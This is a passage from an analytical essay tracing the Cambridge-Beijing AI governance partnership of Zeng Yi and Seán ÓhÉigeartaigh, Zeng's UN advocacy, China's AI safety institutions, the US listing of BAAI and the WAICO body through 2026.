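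Their programme's first report, on using AI for sustainable development, contained more than 30 case studies from around the world. China Daily reported that Zeng chaired a seminar on the draft in Beijing in March 2025 and that ÓhÉigeartaigh gave the closing remarks. On 14 April, WIC released the report in Hong Kong, where ÓhÉigeartaigh spoke by video about helping low- and middle-income countries benefit from AI, according to China Daily. The 2020 paper had recommended research on those countries, though with local experts guiding decisions about using the technology there.

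The second report was more political, calling for a global system of AI governance centred on the United Nations. Experts discussed the outline in June and a draft in September, and Zeng and ÓhÉigeartaigh presented the final version at Wuzhen on 8 November 2025. China Daily said that experts had "unanimously acknowledged the integrity and constructiveness" of the report. This language is promotional, and most accounts of these meetings come from WIC or Chinese state media. The accounts are good evidence that the meetings took place, but they do not establish that anyone there argued freely.

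*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) lists Zeng and ÓhÉigeartaigh as co-leads, but its whole writing group came from WIC and Chinese research institutions, including CASIA and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, where Zeng is dean. BAAI had one person on the long list of contributors. The list also includes Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton and Vincent Müller, a philosopher in Germany who was one of ChinUK's collaborating fellows, but no one from an American university or AI developer. Some contributors only commented on the text, so being listed doesn't mean they agreed with it.

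The opening chapter says that some countries seek strategic advantage through export controls and "technological blockades", and that this "zero-sum game mindset" leaves less room for cooperation. It cites China's rules on labelling AI-generated content as an example of how to reduce risks. The 2020 paper was more even-handed, listing controversial uses of AI in both the United States and China. It's unclear how much of the newer text reflects ÓhÉigeartaigh's own views.

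The partners met again on 20 March 2026, at a symposium in Beijing on the risks of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). More than 50 experts attended in person or online, including some from the OECD, UNESCO, Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and the AI developer MiniMax. Zeng presented an outline for a new report on where the world agrees and disagrees about AI risk, a topic close to the research the 2020 paper had proposed. ÓhÉigeartaigh helped to close the meeting. The World Internet Conference (2026) planned to release the findings at the Wuzhen summit that autumn and to publish a report every year. The summit ended on 5 November, but Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026) doesn't mention the frontier report, so it is unclear whether it came out on time.

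ChinUK's status is less clear. Its list of activities stops at 2021, and its six research fellows all belong to CASIA. In November 2026 the state news site Guangming Online introduced Zeng as a professor at Renmin University and didn't mention CASIA, so it is uncertain who now runs ChinUK in Beijing.

### Results against the recommendations

The partners did most on the recommendations that needed little money and no permission from governments.

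| Recommendation in 2020 | What followed | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| Joint research agendas | A survey report by BAAI's ethics centre and ChinUK; two WIC reports in 2025 and a third planned for 2026 | Partly met, but Chinese institutions supplied the writing group for the November 2025 report |
| Translation of key documents | Five documents in two volumes | Started in 2021, with no later volume listed |
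| Conferences that alternate between continents | Meetings in Cambridge and Beijing in 2019; later WIC events in Beijing, Hong Kong and Wuzhen, some with speakers online | Met in 2019, but the WIC meetings were all in China |
| Exchanges for doctoral students and postdocs | The 2020 academies' dialogue suggested fellowships | No exchange programme in ChinUK's public record |
| Easier visas for AI researchers | Depended on governments | Outside the partners' control |

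The lack of an exchange programme matters most for the paper's theory that people who work together early in their careers will understand each other better later. Without one, the cooperation has depended heavily on Zeng and ÓhÉigeartaigh, and would be hard to continue if either left.

### Scholars and the AI race

Relations between governments made this kind of work harder. Gabbott's article *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, in the Berggruen Institute's magazine Noema, cited Stanford University's 2022 AI Index on cross-border research. American and Chinese researchers co-wrote far more AI articles than researchers from any other two countries, but the number had fallen as tensions grew. In 2018 the Trump administration seriously considered banning all student visas for Chinese nationals. In a 2021 survey of nearly 2,000 scientists, more than 42 percent of those of Chinese descent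 in the United States said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

These figures are for the United States around the time of the workshops, whereas a Chinese student going to Cambridge would need a British visa. Still, the decline suggests that political tension can reduce cooperation even when scholars want it, which is a problem for the hope expressed in the 2020 paper that academics could lead the way.

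ÓhÉigeartaigh defended that hope in an interview with Gabbott by pointing to the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons, where American and Soviet scientists kept sharing their views during the Cold War "even when trust and cooperation at a government level seemed very far away". Zeng and ÓhÉigeartaigh have also kept talking through a bad period.

But Pugwash brought together people from the two rival superpowers, including some who had worked on the weapons themselves. The Cambridge-Beijing partnership linked Britain and China, although according to the 2020 paper the worst mistrust was between China and the United States. Chinese AI companies took part in the partnership's later meetings, but the published lists of participants name no American ones. Pugwash meetings were also private, as was the 2019 workshop on trust. The partners posted recordings of the 2021 and 2022 workshops, which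 lets more people hear the discussion but gives speakers a reason to be careful.

In the same interview, ÓhÉigeartaigh questioned whether the United States and China were in an AI race at all: "If there is a race, it's between U.S. tech companies." ÓhÉigeartaigh worried that companies used the need to stay ahead of China as an excuse to move too fast. Gabbott gives some support for this concern. In 2018 Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, told a Senate hearing that certain privacy rules for facial recognition could put American companies behind Chinese ones. An executive of the US Chamber of Commerce later used a similar argument against privacy guidelines.

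These examples show that American businesses found China useful as an argument against regulation. The competition could still have been real, since companies can race each other and a foreign rival at the same time. China's own 2017 plan shows that American companies didn't invent the idea of competition between the two countries.

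## Zeng's case for global governance and the obstacles to it, 2023–2026

From 2023, Zeng made the case for cooperation to governments, mainly at the United Nations. The 2020 paper had argued that experts could help rival states agree on the nature of a problem, and Zeng now had a chance to try this. Zeng briefed the UN Security Council on AI on 18 July 2023, and later that year became one of the 39 experts chosen by the Secretary-General to advise on governing it.

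### A central role for the UN

By then Zeng was expressing more alarm about AI in public. Zeng signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In May Zeng signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

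Zeng gave the Security Council the same warning. *AI for the good of international peace and security*, the text of his briefing from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, gives two reasons why AI might cause human extinction. In the short term, people have no protection against systems that exploit human weaknesses, even though Zeng thought the AI of 2023 only processed information and understood nothing about life or death. In the long term, nobody has given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect humankind, and finding one may take decades.

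Zeng suspected that people would first have to change how they treat each other and other species. In a November 2025 lecture, summarised in Yenching Academy's *Zeng Yi*, he asked why anyone would expect mercy from a superintelligence when humans hardly think of protecting ants. The comparison is memorable but a weak argument, because it doesn't explain why a machine would copy the way people treat ants.

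Zeng's proposals to the Council were more practical. Zeng wanted humans to keep effective control of all AI-enabled weapons and to make every final decision on using nuclear weapons, and opposed using AI to automate negotiations between countries. Zeng also asked the Council to consider a working group of experts on AI, peace and security, because experts could work more flexibly than diplomats and agree more easily. The UN as a whole, Zeng said, "must play a central role" in setting up a framework for AI.

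The Security Council was an awkward place for such a group because the United States, China and Russia can each veto its resolutions. Any agreement among the experts might therefore have achieved little. The UN later took a similar step through the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, by setting up an independent scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it.

Zeng gave a fuller argument in a speech in Beijing in September 2024, *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation* (International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance). (The centre dates the event to 13 September, but the World Internet Conference's *Zeng Yi* (2024) reported it on 6 September and dates it to the 3rd, which must be closer.) Zeng argued that no country can guarantee that its AI is safe, that AI systems depend on networks that connect countries,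 and that the countries with the most advanced AI face its risks first. So no country can manage AI safety alone, and even the leading countries have a selfish reason to cooperate. To support the claim that these countries face the risks first, Zeng cited unnamed "research data" showing that they have more AI incidents, though they may also be better at recording them.

Zeng then criticised two existing approaches, "small yard and high fence" and "large yard with small gate". The first phrase comes from American technology policy. Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, used it to defend strict export controls on only a few sensitive technologies. Zeng doesn't define the second phrase. It may mean a large group of countries that admits others only on narrow terms, but that is a guess.

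Sullivan's phrase was about trade, but Zeng used it to criticise safety governance. A government can restrict trade with a country and still cooperate with it on safety. The Biden administration restricted chip exports to China, yet both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023.

By late 2025 Zeng was describing a more modest role for the UN. "We cannot expect one platform to solve all problems," Zeng said in *Expert* (2025), a report on a programme by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. Groups such as the G20 and BRICS would deal with their own challenges, and the UN would connect their efforts. In the November lecture, Zeng called the UN the only legitimate body that represents all countries equitably, but admitted that it is inefficient and short of money.

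Zeng also told the students that global AI governance was "at risk of failure" and recommended agreeing on specific solutions, such as technical standards for privacy, instead of one model for everyone. This is close to the argument in the 2020 paper that countries can cooperate without sharing all their values or rules.

### The case for starting with allies

Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI developer Anthropic, made a well-known case for a bloc in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to secure the supply chain for powerful AI, block or delay its rivals' access to chips, and gain a lead, even a temporary one. The coalition would then share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in return for their support. Amodei has a commercial interest here, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, but that doesn't determine whether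 his argument is right.

One advantage of a bloc is that it can act faster than the UN, where governments discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years before agreeing to start developing rules for them. In November 2023, the United States and Britain announced the first two AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced AI. A year later, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Francisco, without China as a member.

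Allies can also check more of each other's work. The network's members have cooperated on joint testing of frontier models, and a government is more likely to let scientists from an ally examine such a model than scientists from a rival. Some tests measure whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, so sharing the methods might give a rival useful knowledge. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, reports that American policymakers worry about this when considering technical cooperation with China.

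But the network depended heavily on the United States, its leading member. The founding director of the American institute resigned soon after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. The United States had committed $11 million to the network, including $3.8 million through its foreign aid agency, which the new administration largely dismantled. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute but kept many of its functions.

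Zeng answers the case for blocs by arguing that AI risks cross borders. The report that Zeng and ÓhÉigeartaigh co-led for the World Internet Conference in 2025 develops this point, arguing that one country or region can't effectively control AI through its own rules, yet no country can escape the effects. Some of its evidence is poor. The report cites 11,079 cyber incidents that the EU's cybersecurity agency recorded in a year, of which 322, or under 3 percent, affected several member states. These figures also cover all cyberattacks, whether or not they involved AI.

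A better reason is that China has some of the world's leading developers, and a bloc without China can't make rules for them. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it called the world's largest open-source model (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, Associated Press). Anyone can download such a model and run it in another country. If the worry is human extinction, one careless developer outside the bloc could be enough to cause it.

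I think this defeats the idea of a permanent bloc without China, but not Amodei's idea of a bloc that grows.

 

Zeng also does not explain, in either the 2023 briefing or the 2024 speech, how the UN would verify that a country was keeping its promises.

Singer and colleagues suggest that safety ideas can spread without a bloc or a UN framework when each country adopts them for its own reasons. A similar hope appears in the 2020 paper. For example, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to set risk thresholds at which they would take extra precautions. A Chinese industry alliance later wrote its own version, which 17 Chinese companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Such promises are voluntary, however, and outsiders can't easily tell whether companies keep them.

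### Zeng's safety institutions

China had no AI safety institute when the first ones opened, and Zeng was one of several people who tried to fill the gap. In June 2024, Zeng announced a Chinese AI Safety Network, and Chinese panellists at BAAI's annual conference spoke favourably of creating a national institute. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete for the role, and some put up websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute.

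Zeng went on to lead the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), which is separate from both BAAI and CASIA. Singer and colleagues describe it as working like a safety institute for the city of Beijing, and think it tests Chinese models for safety. In September 2024 Zeng showed a slide at the UN about a national research network, roughly similar to a safety institute, but months passed without an official announcement.

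The national body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, appeared in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. (MIRI dates the association's founding to June, when the Carnegie paper came out.) It is a coalition of existing institutions, including BAAI and Tsinghua University. Zeng was one of the notable figures who helped build it, but it is centred at Tsinghua, whose address and telephone number it uses.

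Singer and colleagues found that the association's main job was to represent China abroad. It had no visible staff or budget of its own, whereas the British institute started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. The association's website was only in English, and its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

They thought that the government backed the association mainly to gain a part in global discussions, and that economic growth remained its priority at home. They also thought that the experts involved were genuinely worried about catastrophe. Both can be true. The arrangement gives officials respected scientists to speak for China, and gives the scientists a better chance of being heard by officials.

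The association's founding proposals resemble Zeng's position in late 2025. They make the UN the central platform for consultation and give safety institutes an active role in discussing common risks and sharing good practice. But the association also showed that China was willing to work outside the UN, its usual choice of venue.

### The US listing of BAAI

On 25 March 2025 the US Commerce Department added 80 organisations from several countries to its Entity List, including BAAI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the legal text, accuses BAAI and a company called Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology of acquiring or trying to acquire American items to support China's military modernisation. It also says the two "have developed large artificial intelligence (AI) models and advanced computing chips for defense purposes". The bureau published no evidence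 for these claims and did not say which of the two had done what.

BAAI called the decision a "mistake" and demanded that Washington withdraw it, according to Chen in *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI cooperation*. It described itself as a non-governmental, non-profit institution that had released around 200 open-source models, with nearly 600 million downloads. Cheng (2025) reports in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* that BAAI also cited its part in international dialogues on AI safety.

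This reply doesn't settle whether the American accusation is true. A ministry and a city government set up the academy, so "non-governmental" overstates its independence. Armies can also download open models. But outsiders can't judge the accusation without seeing the evidence.

The listing restricts the supply of goods, software and technology. Anyone sending BAAI an item covered by US export rules needs a licence, which officials refuse by default. The rule also covers some products made outside the United States, so a British supplier could need an American licence. It does not forbid people to meet BAAI's researchers or write papers with them, and US export rules generally do not cover published research. An ethics workshop could therefore go ahead, but a project that needed American chips or unpublished technical data might not.

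The rule lists BAAI and four versions of its name, but not CASIA, Beijing-AISI or Zeng. BAAI's own ethics centre, however, was part of the listed academy. By April 2025, Zeng's profile for a Singapore government conference on AI listed CASIA and Beijing-AISI but no post at BAAI.

CASIA is easy to confuse with other institutes that Washington has restricted. George Mason University (2022) told its researchers that the government had listed the Shenyang Institute of Automation, a separate body that also belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. CASIA itself has also attracted suspicion. *Five Companies Affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences Institute of Automation*, a document from Senator Blackburn's office, proposed listing companies linked to CASIA, including Vistek, which said its "safe city" products were used for anti-terrorism work in Xinjiang.

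The Wire China predicted that the BAAI listing would make it harder for countries to work together on AI's risks, and Singer and colleagues thought it could add to the barriers between American institutions and the Chinese safety association. There is no public record of the listing stopping any joint work between Zeng and Cambridge. In July 2025, the World Internet Conference (2025) still described ÓhÉigeartaigh as co-director of ChinUK.

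That November Zeng and ÓhÉigeartaigh launched another joint project, a research network called AIR Net, with support from an alliance of scientific organisations linked to China's Belt and Road programme. In its first statement, *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025), the network asks researchers to take a neutral, long-term view and to act as bridges in global cooperation. Its expert group includes people from Germany, Brazil, Russia, Turkey and Kenya. BAAI is not among the institutions on the network's list of members, though nothing connects this with the American decision. Less visible effects of that decision are also hard to rule out, because there is no record when a scholar decides not to write to BAAI.

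### Zeng and Chinese government policy

Zeng's views on institutions are close to the government's. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China supported discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. In his 2024 speech, Zeng praised a China-led UN resolution on helping countries build their AI capacity and used the official phrase "a community with a shared future in cyberspace". He also said that safety governance was not a contest for international influence, although the Chinese government gains influence from leading such resolutions.

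Zeng and Chinese officials differed mainly in how seriously they spoke of catastrophe. At the Security Council meeting where Zeng warned of extinction, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, warned instead about losing control of AI. He compared it to a "runaway wild horse" and wanted people to be able to stop it at critical moments. As late as September 2026, CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers largely saw AI as powerful but governable.

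The gap has since narrowed. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that in November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The China scholar Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The warning may reflect only the journal's view, and unlike the letter Zeng signed in 2023, the article did not call for slowing AI down.

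### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's main institutional project is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO has its headquarters. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) places it outside the UN system.

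There is a reasonable case for calling WAICO global. A month before the signing, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said all parties were welcome to join (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as calling WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative and saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Many of the founders are poorer countries that had little say in the network of safety institutes.

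The membership looks more like a bloc. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is President Xi's clearest play* reports that no Western country signed. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told the Associated Press that WAICO could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains whose members include Japan, Britain and India.

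For now, WAICO is a China-led group. Its 29 founders are about 15 percent of the UN's 193 members and include neither the United States nor any European Union country, so it can't claim to represent the world. China says other countries can join, but they may not want to join a body based in Shanghai that they had little part in designing.

Zeng does not appear to have commented publicly on WAICO since the signing. The World Internet Conference report of November 2025 mentions China's proposal in its survey of existing efforts, but that is not a personal endorsement. Zeng's remarks from that autumn are consistent with WAICO being one of many platforms connected by the UN, but not with it replacing the UN, which Zeng called the only legitimate body representing every country.

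### Zeng's position in 2026

On 29 April 2026 Zeng spoke by video at a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders had organised at the US Capitol. The other speakers were Xue Lan of Tsinghua, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher David Krueger, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Zeng said there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

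Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen criticised Sanders for inviting scientists from China. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could too. Pekingnology, a newsletter on China, described a wider debate in Washington over whether the two countries could discuss AI safety separately from their contest for technological leadership.

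Zeng repeated the warning about extinction at the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July, in almost the same words as in 2023. Guancha's *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) also reports Zeng as saying that nobody will ever build a completely safe AI, and that people should therefore never let AI make decisions for them. That conclusion is too strong, because human decision-makers are not completely safe either. It makes more sense for nuclear weapons, where one mistake could be irreversible, than for spam filters.

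In November 2025, China Daily still listed Zeng at CASIA. Guancha later introduced Zeng as a chair professor at Renmin University and dean of Beijing-AISI, so the move to Renmin seems to have come between the two reports.

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. On 20 November, a day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. Zeng had asked the Security Council for human control of weapons three years earlier, but the two leaders discussed it bilaterally rather than through the UN. China's short record of the meeting gives few details of what they agreed.
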